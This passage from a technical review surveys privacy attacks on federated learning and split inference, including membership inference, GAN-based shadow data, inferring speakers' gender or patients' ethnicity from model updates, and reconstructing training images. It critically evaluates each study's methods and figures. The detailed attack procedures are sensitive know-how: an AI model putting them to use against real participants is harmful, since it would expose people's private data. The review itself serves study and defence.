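A second network, which processes the scan slice by slice, gave similar results. Differences between the sites made the best attacks stronger, but a participant who picked its victim at random would have done no better than guessing.

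In the third split, the accuracy of attacks on site 8 varied widely with the attacker. Site 4's attack was right 83% of the time and site 7's 81%, but site 6's only 27%. All three attacked through the same shared model, using classifiers trained on different scans.

### Why the attacker's data must resemble the victim's

Site 6's classifier did much worse than guessing on site 8, so it had learned a pattern that was reversed there. The most likely explanation is age. Gupta and colleagues noticed that attacks worked better between sites with similar data, which here means patients of similar ages. If a site's patients are mostly old, so are its known members, while its non-members come from a test set of mixed ages. The classifier also receives the person's true age with each scan, so it can learn to classify old people as members.

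A made-up example shows that age alone could produce accuracies much like the real ones. Suppose that 90% of the attacker's members are over 60, compared with 40% of the unseen scans, and that the classifier flags everyone over 60. If the victim's patients have the same age distribution as the attacker's, the classifier correctly flags 90% of members and clears 60% of non-members, so its accuracy is 75%. If only 10% of the victim's patients are over 60, the accuracy drops to 35%. The classifier would get these results without having learned anything about what the model memorised.

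Two other results fit the same explanation. The shared model overfitted less when the ages differed, which should have weakened the attacks. Its average error was 0.85 years higher on test scans than on training scans in the first split, but only 0.40 years higher in the second and 0.64 in the third. And when the attackers used only gradient sizes, without the true and predicted ages, the average for successful attacks in the third split fell from 64.1% to 59.0%, while the number of successes rose from 25 to 29.

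The results above 80% are therefore weak evidence that a participant can identify individual members at another site. A test with non-members of the same ages as the victim's patients would settle the question, but Gupta and colleagues don't report one. The 60% from the first split is more trustworthy, because age can't reveal membership there. But it is only slightly better than guessing, and they don't report how well the attack performs at low false-positive rates.

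Similar ages and equal numbers don't fully explain attack accuracy. In the second split, site 3 attacked site 8 with 67% accuracy, but site 8 attacked site 3 with only 60%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to some age groups more than others.

The effect of the number of known records is harder to judge. Gupta and colleagues also attacked models trained centrally on 7,312 scans, giving the attacker 1,500 known members (21% of the training set) and 1,500 unseen scans. The attack was 78% accurate on the three-dimensional network and 83% accurate on the other, far above the federated results. But the central models had also overfitted much more, so the extra records may have contributed little to the higher accuracy.

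In another test on the central models, the attacker didn't know any members. It trained one shadow model on 5,000 scans and reached 72% and 74%. Those scans made up 68% of the target's training set, although the attacker didn't know this and Gupta and colleagues tested the attack on other scans. Even with this much data, the shadow model helped the attacker less than 1,500 scans whose membership it knew, which is the kind of knowledge a participant already has.

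Gupta and colleagues never varied only the size of the attacker's share. In the third split, the number of scans and the ages changed together, so their results can't show how many records a participant needs, or whether an attacker with 100 scans would do much worse than one with 1,000. An attacker with a small share probably needs a simpler classifier. One layer's gradient contains 16,384 numbers per scan, and the classifier had at most 2,000 scans to learn from. *Federated Learning Empowered by Generative Content* (2023) gives its attacker only a tiny amount of training data and a classifier with a single input, the shared model's loss on the record.

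### Generating the missing records

A participant with too few records can try to manufacture more. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey, trace this approach to *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020). It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to increase the following sum and G to reduce it:

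Σ log D(x) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z)))

where x is a real image. D normally needs a large set of real images, which this attacker doesn't have. But the other participants have already trained the shared model on theirs, so the attacker can use the shared model as D.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage*, describe the procedure for an attacker that otherwise follows the protocol.

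1. The attacker takes part in each round of training like everyone else.
2. It also copies the shared parameters into its discriminator. The shared model sorts images into classes and has no category for fakes, so some versions add one, as *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) explains.
3. It trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator assigns to a chosen class, such as the digit 2.
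4. It keeps the images that the discriminator puts in that class, and repeats the process for the other classes. As the shared model improves from round to round, the generated images should come to look more like the other participants' data.

The attacker now has examples of digits that were missing from its own data. In the version that Bai, Hu and colleagues describe, it trains its shadow models on these examples.

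*GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* reports an attack accuracy of 98%. This figure is hard to interpret because Bai, Hu and colleagues list only random guessing as a comparison. Measuring what the generated images contributed would require the accuracy of the same attack using only the participant's own records.

A more basic problem with the attack by Chen and colleagues is that a good digit classifier would score well on the task without detecting whether anyone had trained on a particular image. Chen and colleagues assume that participants announce which classes they hold and that no two hold the same class. If participant 2 has announced the digits 2 and 7, the attacker classifies an image and attributes it to participant 2's data if the result is a 2 or a 7. The attacker would give the same answer for a newly written 2 that no participant had trained on. Chen and colleagues recognise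 that hospitals will often have classes in common and treat that as a separate case.

Generated records may also behave differently from real members. The shared model wasn't trained on them, so it can't have memorised them, but it may still be very confident about them because the attacker adjusted the generator to raise that confidence. An attack classifier that used them as examples of non-members could learn that high confidence indicates a non-member, when it usually indicates a member. Shadow training avoids this error because the attacker knows which images its shadow model was trained on. But generated images tend to be typical of their class, while unusual real records are the most exposed to membership inference. A shadow model trained on typical images gives the attacker little information about how the target model treats unusual records.

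Labels are another source of error. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *ALGANs* that generated records come without labels, and that labelling them with the target model is unreliable when its output is ambiguous. They instead use active learning, which concentrates the labelling effort on the most informative records, and report high attack accuracy.

### Attacks that need less shadow data, or none

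Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use public records instead of generated ones in *Who Owns This Sample*. They attack networks that classify scientific papers using the citations between them. Five participants, each holding part of the citation graph, train these networks together. The attacker downloads a different public citation graph and trains a shadow model on it. It then trains a classifier to recognise members from the output of the shadow model's first layer, and applies that classifier to the shared model's output for the paper it is interested in.

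The attack's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.84 on Cora, a standard citation graph, depending on how the server combined the updates. It was about 0.86 on Citeseer and between 0.65 and 0.72 on PubMed. An earlier GAN-based attack scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same three graphs, close to guessing. This is a poor result for generated data, but the designers of a rival method reported it, and it is weak evidence of how well generated data would work for images.

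These figures are probably too favourable, because Li and colleagues tried several public graphs and reported the one that worked best for each target. A real attacker couldn't make that choice without already knowing who the members were. Without the public graph, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.58 on Cora and from 0.72 to 0.60 on PubMed. With only part of the graph, it was 0.68 on PubMed. This last test is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the quantity of shadow data, but cutting up a graph also removes citations, so quantity wasn't the only thing that changed.

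Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, use no shadow model and no data except the image in question. The attacker blurs the image in K steps by reducing its resolution and enlarging it again, and watches the model's confidence in its original answer. The idea is that a model recognises a memorised image partly by its fine details, so its confidence should fall faster when they disappear. The score is the average loss of confidence per step:

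S = (confidence in the original image − confidence in the most blurred one) / K

The attack was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier that ten participants had trained on 5,000 images each. With five steps, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for an attack that uses only the model's confidence. To find 80% of the members, the attacker wrongly flagged 19% of non-members. That is half as many as with the simpler attack, but still far too many for the attacker to be confident about any one person. The attack needs only the final model's predictions, so an outside customer could run it too.

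Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki report that a smoother method of enlarging the last image lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.72. But the formula uses only the first and last images, and after five steps the last one should be a single flat colour, so the method of enlarging it should make almost no difference. The experiment can't have worked quite as they describe it, and the 0.88 result needs to be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

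A participant willing to break the protocol can also tamper with the shared model to test whether a record was used in training. In a 2019 attack by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, described by Bai, Hu and colleagues, the attacker changes its parameters to increase the loss on a chosen record and sends them to the server. If another participant has that record, its next round of training lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss stays high. *GBMIA* also raises the loss on a record, but then combines two simple measurements, whether the model's prediction is correct and how large the gradient is, so the attacker doesn't have to train a classifier. Either a participant or the server can use this attack.

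### What averaging hides

All these attackers see the other participants' updates only after the server has averaged them. With eight equal participants, the victim's update makes up an eighth of each change to the shared model, and with a hundred it makes up a hundredth. The attacker can subtract its own update, which leaves only the victim's update if there are two participants, but the combined updates of the other seven if there are eight.

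Averaging also weakens the evidence because the shared model learns from everyone's records and so depends less on any one of them. Ma, Yao and Xu (2023), in *PPIDSG*, state that this reduces the overfitting that membership inference relies on, so they gave their own attacker, a server, the separate models. Chen and colleagues likewise expect attacks to become less accurate as more participants join. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the signal remains after averaging over eight sites. They used eight sites throughout, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as the number of participants grows.

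A server that receives separate updates can use the other clients in place of shadow models. In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the server computes the gradient that a record would produce and scores each client's update by how closely it resembles that gradient. The clients' datasets don't overlap, so at most one client has the record. When the server tests a target client, the other clients' scores indicate what to expect from a client that never trained on the record, much like the "out" models in LiRA. The server checks whether the target's score stands out from the rest and averages the result over many rounds. The server needs no data of its own, but it must see each client's update separately, so neither a participant nor a server under secure aggregation can run this attack.

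Averaging also hides which participant held a record. When site 4 attacked site 8, the researchers knew that the scans came from site 8, but the attacker's classifier could indicate only that some participant had probably trained on them. To identify the participant, Li and colleagues had to let their attacker intercept the gradients that the others sent to the server. Even then, in one set of tests, the attacker identified the right participant 59% of the time with three participants and 28% with ten, compared with 33% and 10% for guessing.

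## Inferring attributes and records from model updates

A server that receives each client's update separately can learn about a client even if it has none of the client's records to test. The update reflects how the client's data changed the model, which may depend on whose data it was. The server doesn't know in advance how an update from a woman's phone differs from one from a man's, but it can find out by running its own federation on recordings of people whose gender it knows.

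### A speaker's gender from an emotion-recognition model

In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tested this on models that classify a speech recording as neutral, happy, sad or angry. They used gender as an example of a trait that speakers hadn't agreed to disclose. The attacker was the server, or anyone else who could read the clients' updates. The attacker knew the model's architecture and training settings but had no recordings from the victims. The attack had five steps.

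1. The attacker collects public recordings of people whose gender it knows and assigns them to simulated clients.
2. It trains an emotion-recognition model on these clients by federated learning, copying the real federation's architecture and settings. Feng and colleagues trained five of these shadow federations.
3. In every round, it saves each simulated client's update and labels it with the speaker's gender.
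4. It trains an attack classifier to predict gender from an update.
5. It applies the classifier to the real clients' updates.

One shadow federation produces a labelled example for every client in every round, so the attacker soon has thousands.

When each client sends the gradient from a single batch of recordings, the classifier can use it directly. When clients send changed parameters instead, the attacker first calculates the average gradient per training step, which Feng and colleagues call a pseudo-gradient:

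g′ = (θ − θₖ) / (T·η)

where θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, θₖ for the parameters that client k returns, T for the number of steps and η for the learning rate. If a parameter falls from 0.500 to 0.499 over two steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, its pseudo-gradient is 0.001 / (2 × 0.0005) = 1.

The recordings came from three collections of acted speech. Each collection in turn served as the victims' data, while the attacker used the other two. Two of the collections had few speakers, so Feng and colleagues divided each person's recordings among ten clients, as if one person owned ten devices. They tried six ways of converting speech into input features, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy. The shares compare whole collections, before either side set aside test data.

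| Victims' collection | Victims' recordings and speakers | Attacker's recordings (share of victims') and speakers | Accuracy from single gradients | Accuracy from pseudo-gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 2,943 from 10 people | 9,378 (319%) from 103 people | 82–95% | 79–94% |
| CREMA-D | 4,798 from 91 people | 7,523 (157%) from 22 people | 73–87% | 70–84% |
| MSP-Improv | 4,580 from 12 people | 7,741 (169%) from 101 people | 88–97% | 80–94% |

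Each collection has nearly equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The attacker did much better with only one update per client, even though its own recordings came from different people and studies than the clients' did.

The attack did worst on CREMA-D. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger number of speakers made the updates more varied. But the attacker also had fewer voices to learn from in that test, 22 compared with more than 100 in the others. A classifier trained on 11 women may learn the peculiarities of their voices instead of what women's voices have in common. For this kind of attack, the number of people in the shadow data probably matters more than the number of recordings. The high scores on the other two collections are imprecise because they come from tests on only 10 and 12 people. Consistently misclassifying one person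 would lower the accuracy by eight to ten points.

Nearly all of the information came from the first layer. With pseudo-gradients, a classifier that saw only the first layer's part of the update was right 70–94% of the time, compared with 52–61% for the second layer and 50–59% for the last. This is partly because the gradient for a first-layer weight is an input feature multiplied by an error signal, averaged over the recordings, so the client's speech features enter it directly. Later layers receive only what the first layer has extracted for recognising emotion. The first layer is also four to eight times as large as the second, which gives the classifier more values to learn from.

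### Adding noise to the updates

Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested whether clients could hide their gender by adding noise to their updates. They used differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values require more noise. A second parameter, δ, is roughly the probability that the limit fails. Each client shortens its gradient if it exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to its parameters with standard deviation

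σ = s·√(2qR·ln(1/δ)) / ε

where s is the most that one recording can change the update, q is the share of clients in each round (10%) and R is the number of rounds (200).

The table shows their results averaged over the three collections and two types of input features. Both columns give the average accuracy across classes, so guessing would score 25% on emotion and 50% on gender.

| ε | Emotion recognition | Gender inference from one update |
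|---|---|---|
| no noise | 59% | 86% |
| 50 | 58% | 61% |
| 25 | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 57% | 51% |
| 5 | 54% | 50% |

Adding a little noise nearly defeated an attacker who had only one update, and it barely harmed the model. But a server normally receives several updates from each client. A client that joins 10% of 200 rounds sends about 20, and averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, while keeping whatever the updates have in common. In one example with ε = 50, the attack reached 82.3% when it used all of a client's updates. When ε was 10 or less, the extra updates made little difference.

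The protection at ε = 10 is weaker than it sounds. Feng and colleagues set δ to 0.5, but a more usual value is 0.00001. By their formula, the same noise would correspond to an ε of about 41 at the usual δ. They also reused the attack classifier from the 2021 study, which was not trained on noisy updates. An attacker who knew the noise level could add the same noise in its shadow federations and train a classifier on the resulting updates.

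The guarantee is also a poor fit for preventing gender inference, because it limits what an update reveals about any one recording, while gender affects all of a speaker's recordings. Enough noise can still hide a speaker's gender, as it did here, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

### Four trainings of the same network

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, found that the success of property inference can vary greatly between training runs. They re-ran Melis and colleagues' 2019 attack on a network that classifies faces by gender. The attacker wanted to know whether a batch of 32 training photographs showed Black people.

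This attacker has a copy of the shared model, so it doesn't need a shadow federation. It runs batches of its own photographs through the model, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier on the resulting gradients. It then applies the classifier to the victim's gradient, where guessing would be right half the time.

Mazzone and colleagues trained the same network four times. Using the gradient of the first fully connected layer, the attack was 95%, 53%, 66% and 99.9% accurate. They averaged each figure over several attack classifiers, so the differences probably come from how the target network happened to train. The attack was at least 87% accurate on every layer of the fourth network, but at most 74% accurate on any layer of the second. On a different network, which recognised handwritten letters, the attack did no better than guessing at telling capitals from lower-case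 letters.

An accuracy from a single trained network is therefore poor evidence of how much other networks of the same design would leak. Feng and colleagues report averages over five divisions of the speakers without showing how much the results varied. But their attack reached at least 70% in all 36 combinations of speech collection, input features and type of update, which would be unlikely if it depended on a lucky training run. For a client in a real federation, only one run matters, and researchers don't yet know why some runs leak more than others.

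### Predicting the attribute without the model

An attacker can sometimes predict an attribute without attacking the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) raises this objection to earlier attacks in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to infer one missing value. Imputation, long used in survey research, predicts the missing value from the known ones. An attacker who has enough complete records to train an attack can also use them to train an imputation model.

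In their tests, always guessing the most common value beat three of the four published or adapted attacks in three out of four cases. Only the fourth attack consistently did better. It combined the target's output with imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

A fair test therefore needs a baseline attacker with the same records but no access to the target model. Only the attack's improvement over that baseline comes from the model. The test must also vary the size of the attacker's dataset, because a baseline with plenty of data may do as well as an attacker with access to the model.

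Jayaraman and Evans ran this test on a network that predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a hospital patient had. They trained it on 50,000 records from Texas. The attacker received 10,000 of those records with the patient's ethnicity removed and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. Since 28% of patients were Hispanic, random picks would be right 28% of the time.

An attacker who could only query the model filled in "Hispanic" for each patient and checked how confident the model was in the correct procedure. This was no better than picking at random, so the attacker combined it with imputation. An attacker with white-box access could also look at individual neurons:

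1. It takes its own records, for which it knows the ethnicity, and changes every entry to "Hispanic".
2. It runs them through the target and finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the patients who really are Hispanic from those whose entry it changed.
3. It runs the victims' records through the target in the same way and ranks them by the activity of those ten neurons.

The attacker's records came from the same hospitals but didn't overlap with the training set. The table gives the share of the 100 chosen patients who were Hispanic.

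| Attacker's records (share of training set) | Imputation, no model | Queries plus imputation | Neurons alone | Neurons plus imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 62% | 60% | 49% | 64% |
| 500 (1%) | 39% | 42% | 52% | 51% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 24% | 33% | 47% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model gave no improvement beyond the margin of error. With 500 or 50 records, white-box access improved the attack by at least 12 points. The model had already learned from 50,000 patients how ethnicity relates to the rest of a hospital record, and an attacker needs far fewer examples to find the neurons that respond to ethnicity than to learn that relationship from scratch. White-box access also helped when the attacker had 5,000 unrepresentative records, drawn from small hospitals where fewer patients are Hispanic. Imputation trained on those records was right 44% of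 the time, compared with 49% for the neurons alone.

The gain seemed much larger on census records, where the attacker looked for Asian people. With 500 records, imputation was right 25% of the time and the neuron-based attack 82%. But imputation was right 55% of the time with only 50 records, which suggests that the imputation network trained badly on the 500. A simpler imputation method might have narrowed the gap.

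The neuron attack also worked about equally well on people who weren't in the training set. Jayaraman and Evans removed about 39 Hispanic patients whom the neuron attack identified but imputation missed, then retrained the model. The attack still identified about 23 of them. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1, far stricter than in the speech experiments, didn't help. The model had revealed how ethnicity relates to other facts about patients in general, and removing or hiding one patient's record barely changes that, so patients can't protect themselves by keeping their own records out of the training set.

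The objection applies less directly to the attack on speech. That attacker knows nothing about a speaker except the update, so without it the attacker would guess correctly only about half the time. The improvement from 50% to about 85% comes from the update, which a speaker who never joined the federation wouldn't send. But an attacker who also knew the speaker's first name could usually infer gender from the name, and the update would add little. For a trait like an illness, the baseline would have to include whatever else the server knows about its clients, such as their age or location. Feng and colleagues tested only gender, so their results don't show how well the method works on traits that are harder to guess and affect the voice less.

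### Reconstructing the records behind an update

The same design can recover whole records if the attacker labels each shadow update with the data that produced it instead of with an attribute. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tried this on a model whose owner periodically retrains it on new data. The attacker, who can only query the model, sends the same 100 inputs before and after an update and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers from which to infer the new data.

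To learn how these numbers relate to the data, the attacker trains one shadow model and makes 10,000 copies of it. It updates each copy with a different record, or a different small set of records, and measures how the answers change. It then trains a network to reconstruct the records from those changes. Training a model from scratch takes the most computation, and the attacker does it only once. In the image tests, the attacker trained its shadow model on 10,000 images, as many as the target's training set contained, and needed more for the updates.

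When the update contained one CIFAR-10 photograph, the attack identified its class 96% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The reconstructed photograph had less than half the mean squared error of a random photograph from the same class. For handwritten digits, the error was only about 18% lower than that of a random image from the same class. When the update contained 100 images, the attacker generated 20,000 candidates, grouped them into 100 clusters and kept one from each. For digits, the resulting error was just 5% lower than from submitting the average image of the correct class each time, so the attack revealed little about the individual images.

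Salem and colleagues always used 10,000 shadow updates, so their results don't show how many the attack needs. They did test how closely the shadow model has to match the target. Giving the shadow model a smaller architecture made less than 2% difference, but training it on data from another city mattered more. In that test, the target predicted the type of a New York location, such as a shop or restaurant, from the times of people's visits, and the attacker trained the shadow model on Los Angeles data. Accuracy in identifying the new location's type fell only from 97% to 89%, but the error in reconstructing the record itself rose by about 60%.

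A participant in federated learning could compare the shared model before and after a round in the same way. But the other clients may together train on thousands of records in that round, and Salem and colleagues tested updates on no more than 100.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) asked how much a finished model reveals about a single training record in the worst case. Their attacker knows every other training record, the training algorithm and the final parameters. They don't regard this attacker as realistic, but they assume it because a defence that works against it will also work against anyone who knows less.

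For some simple models, this attacker can calculate the missing record exactly and needs no shadow models. When the owner trains a logistic regression to completion, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. The attacker adds up the gradients of the records it knows, and the missing record's gradient is the negative of that total. Each part of the gradient is the model's error on the record multiplied by one of the record's features. Most such models include a constant feature equal to 1, so the part for that feature equals the error. If the missing gradient is 0.2 for the constant and 10 for age, the person's age is 10 / 0.2 = 50. The method works whether or not the model has overfitted.

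Neural networks don't allow such a direct calculation, so the attacker uses shadow models. It gathers extra records that weren't in the training set and, for each one, trains a separate shadow model on all the known records plus that one. It then uses the resulting pairs of parameters and extra records to train another network, the reconstructor, which takes a model's parameters and outputs the record. Finally, the attacker applies the reconstructor to the target model's parameters.

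Balle and colleagues used a stricter standard than *Updates-Leak*, comparing each reconstruction with the most similar image the attacker already had. An attack that does no better than that image gives the attacker little new information. On CIFAR-10, the average squared error was 0.0049 for the reconstructions and 0.0291 for the most similar images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to a PSNR of about 23 and 15 dB. On handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0089 and 0.0232.

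Reconstruction quality depended heavily on the number of shadow models. On digits, where the attacker knew 10,000 training images, some reconstructions were already good with 1,000 shadow models, but it took 8,000 for reconstructions to be closer to the original, on average, than the attacker's most similar image. Those 8,000 models required 8,000 images beyond the ones the attacker already knew, equal to 80% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker knew 5,000 images, reconstructions from 5,000 shadow models were closer to the original than about 99% of the attacker's images. With 10,000 shadow models, twice the size of the training set, they were about as close as the attacker's most similar image.

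The extra images could come from a different source. Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, worked almost as well as those from CIFAR-10. The known records keep each shadow model close to the target, so the reconstructor only has to learn from the extra images how a change in one image affects the parameters.

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the random parameters the owner started training from. The error on digits rose from 0.0089 to 0.0695, three times the error of the most similar image. Balle and colleagues then trained 5 million shadow models, using 10,000 extra images with 500 different starting points each, and saw no improvement. A different starting point can change the final parameters far more than a single image does, and with one target model the attacker can't separate the two effects. When the owner trained on small random batches in an unknown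 order, the attack did worse at higher learning rates. The classifiers were small. The one for CIFAR-10 had 55,000 parameters and was only about 40% accurate, while the reconstructor needed 226 million parameters.

Differential privacy stopped these reconstructions even at values of ε too large to prevent membership inference. Balle and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain why. With δ at zero,

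chance of a successful reconstruction ≤ κ·e^ε

where κ is the chance that the best possible blind guess would be close enough to count as a success. If κ is one in a billion for a detailed image, an ε of 10 still keeps the attacker's chance below about 1 in 45,000. For a trait with two equally likely values, κ is 0.5, and the bound rules out nothing once ε exceeds 0.7. The same amount of noise can therefore guarantee that an attacker won't recover a photograph while guaranteeing nothing about whether it shows a man or a woman.

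Participants in a federation know the starting point of each round. But to match this attacker, a participant would also need all the other clients' data except one record, and to know how they trained on it. The reconstructions were also noticeably worse when the attacker first saw the model late in training, as with a digit classifier that was already more than 92% accurate before the missing record was added.

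## Reconstructing inputs without querying the client

In collaborative inference, the cloud server receives a new image's features but no updates or gradients, and it usually can't submit an image of its own to see what features the device computes. In 2019, He and colleagues showed that the server could recover the image quite accurately if the device ran only one layer of the network. When the device ran four, the attack failed, even though the features contained enough information to recover the image.

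The server has its own layers of the real model and labelled images of the same kind as the model's training images. It uses both to train a shadow client, then searches for an image that produces the same features in the shadow client as those it received from the real client.

He and colleagues attacked LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and a larger CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. They split the CIFAR-10 network after the first, fourth or sixth convolutional layer. In some tests, the attacker had the victim's entire training set of 50,000 images. In others, it had different images from the same distribution, but He and colleagues don't state how many, so their results can't show how much data the attack needs.

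### The two objectives

Let f be the client's layers, g the server's layers and f̃ the shadow client. The server runs its own images through f̃ and then g, and adjusts f̃ to minimise

(1/m) · Σ CrossEntropy(g(f̃(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where m is the number of images and yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 90% costs 0.11 and a probability of 10% costs 2.3. The server leaves g unchanged throughout. The real f works well with g, so the attacker hopes that any f̃ that also works well with g will produce similar features.

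The server then receives features v = f(x₀) from the device and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f̃(x) − v‖² + λ·TV(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the image's features in the shadow client and the features received. Many images can produce nearly the same features, and most of them look like noise, so the second term favours smooth images. TV stands for total variation:

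TV(x) = Σ ((xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)^(β/2)

where xᵢ,ⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. He and colleagues set β to 1. A pixel that differs from one neighbour by 3 levels and from the other by 4 then adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the sum. Along a row, a single jump of 100 levels costs the same as a hundred steps of one level, so the term tolerates sharp edges but penalises speckle, where the brightness goes up and down many times.

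The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts. He and colleagues recommend a larger λ when the device runs more layers, because the features then contain less information about the image and the attacker has to rely more on what images usually look like. In the journal version, they relied on the features alone for every cut before LeNet-5's first fully connected layer, setting λ to zero, and set it to 0.1 for cuts after that layer.

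The search starts from a plain grey image and changes its pixels step by step to reduce the total. It took 500 steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 steps, each a tenth as large, for deep cuts. The server trains the shadow client only once but has to repeat the search for every image.

### Attackers with more access

He and colleagues ran the same search for an attacker who knows the client's parameters and can use f itself in place of f̃. They also tested an attacker who doesn't know the parameters but can query the client. This attacker submits its own images, records the features, and trains a decoder, which they call an inverse network, on the resulting pairs. Training minimises the squared difference between the decoder's output and the original image:

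(1/m) · Σ ‖N(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

where N is the inverse network. Its architecture doesn't have to resemble the client's. Once trained, it turns new features into an image in a single pass, with no search and no λ to choose.

The attacker can also use the pairs to train a shadow client on the client's features instead of on labels, and then run the search. This attack is useful to compare with the query-free attack because the two differ mainly in how the attacker trains the shadow client.

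Later inverse networks need much less data. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes one that still has to query the client but works with fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features (under 0.32% of ImageNet-1K) by converting the features into a form that an existing image generator can use.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the SSIM of the recovered images for each attacker, where anything below 0.3 counts as unrecognisable.

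| Attacker's access | Attacker's images | Method | Cut after layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's parameters | none needed | search with the real client | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Queries | victim's | inverse network | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Queries | others, same distribution | inverse network | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Queries | random noise | inverse network | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
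| Queries | same kind | shadow client and search | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| No queries, structure known | victim's | shadow client and search | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| No queries, structure known | others, same distribution | shadow client and search | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| No queries, structure guessed | victim's | shadow client and search | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| No queries, structure guessed | others, same distribution | shadow client and search | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

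When the model was cut after the first layer, the query-free attacker reconstructed inputs well if it knew the structure of the client's layer, and it did no better with the victim's own training images than with other images. When it had to guess the structure, it used two layers instead of one, and the reconstructions were recognisable only if it had the victim's training images.

At the fourth layer, every query-free attempt scored below 0.3. The same search scored 0.69 with both the real client and a shadow client trained by querying, so the search worked and the features still contained enough information to recover the image. The query-free attempts failed because training on labels didn't make the shadow client reproduce the real client's features closely enough.

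PSNR shows the same pattern. At the fourth layer, the search scored 19.5 dB with the real client and 18.0 dB with the shadow client trained by querying, but only 11.3 to 12.7 dB without queries. A plain grey image would score about 12 dB, because the brightness of CIFAR-10 pixels has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, so the journal version's threshold of 10 dB is too low for these photographs.

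At the sixth layer, the search failed even with the real client. Only an inverse network trained on the victim's own images passed the threshold, and it barely did. A query-free attacker at that depth would need both a better shadow client and a better way to invert it.

Small differences in the table probably mean little, because He and colleagues don't report repeated runs. At the fourth layer, for instance, the attacker with the victim's images did better with the wrong structure (0.27) than with the right one (0.18). They also don't report how accurately the shadow clients classified images, so poor training may explain part of the failure.

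The query-free attack looked better on handwritten digits. With LeNet-5 cut after its second convolutional layer, the SSIM ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, above the threshold in all four settings. But the PSNR was only 8.0 to 9.6 dB, and a completely black image would score about 9.5. He and colleagues considered the digits recognisable by eye, so the attack may have recovered their shapes but not their brightness. The journal version's summary of this attack combines the PSNR figures from one setting with the SSIM figures from another, so the 2019 results are preferable.

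### Why correct classification doesn't fix the features

Suppose that the input is just two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The client passes them on unchanged, and the server adds them:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂)

g(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂

The attacker trains a shadow client that happens to swap the two numbers:

f̃(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁)

The sum is the same in either order, so this shadow client gives the right answer on every input, and more training data wouldn't reveal the mistake. Now the client processes (3, 1) and sends the features (3, 1). The attacker looks for an input that its shadow client turns into (3, 1), and finds (1, 3). The features match, so the attacker can't tell from the search that the reconstruction is wrong.

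Swapping is only one of infinitely many possible errors. The shadow client could add any amount t to the first feature and subtract it from the second, because (z₁ + t) + (z₂ − t) is still z₁ + z₂. The changes that a linear map ignores make up its null space, which here contains every pair of the form (t, −t). Writing the server's layers as a matrix W, the shadow client gives the same scores as the real client whenever

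W·(f̃(x) − f(x)) = 0

which means that the difference between their features lies in the null space of W. If the null space contains only zero, f̃(x) has to equal f(x).

A second output is enough to ensure this in the example. Let the server compute both the sum and the difference:

g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂)

The real client's features for (3, 1) now give the scores (4, 2), while the swapped features give (4, −2). Only one pair of features produces (4, 2), because z₁ is half the sum of the two scores and z₂ is half their difference. A shadow client that gets both scores right on every input must therefore produce the real features.

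A linear server has a null space whenever it has fewer outputs than features, and classifiers usually have far fewer. The last layer of a standard LeNet-5 turns 84 numbers into ten scores, so at least 74 independent directions of change don't affect the scores. In the CIFAR-10 network, the server eventually reduces over ten thousand numbers from the fourth convolutional layer to ten scores.

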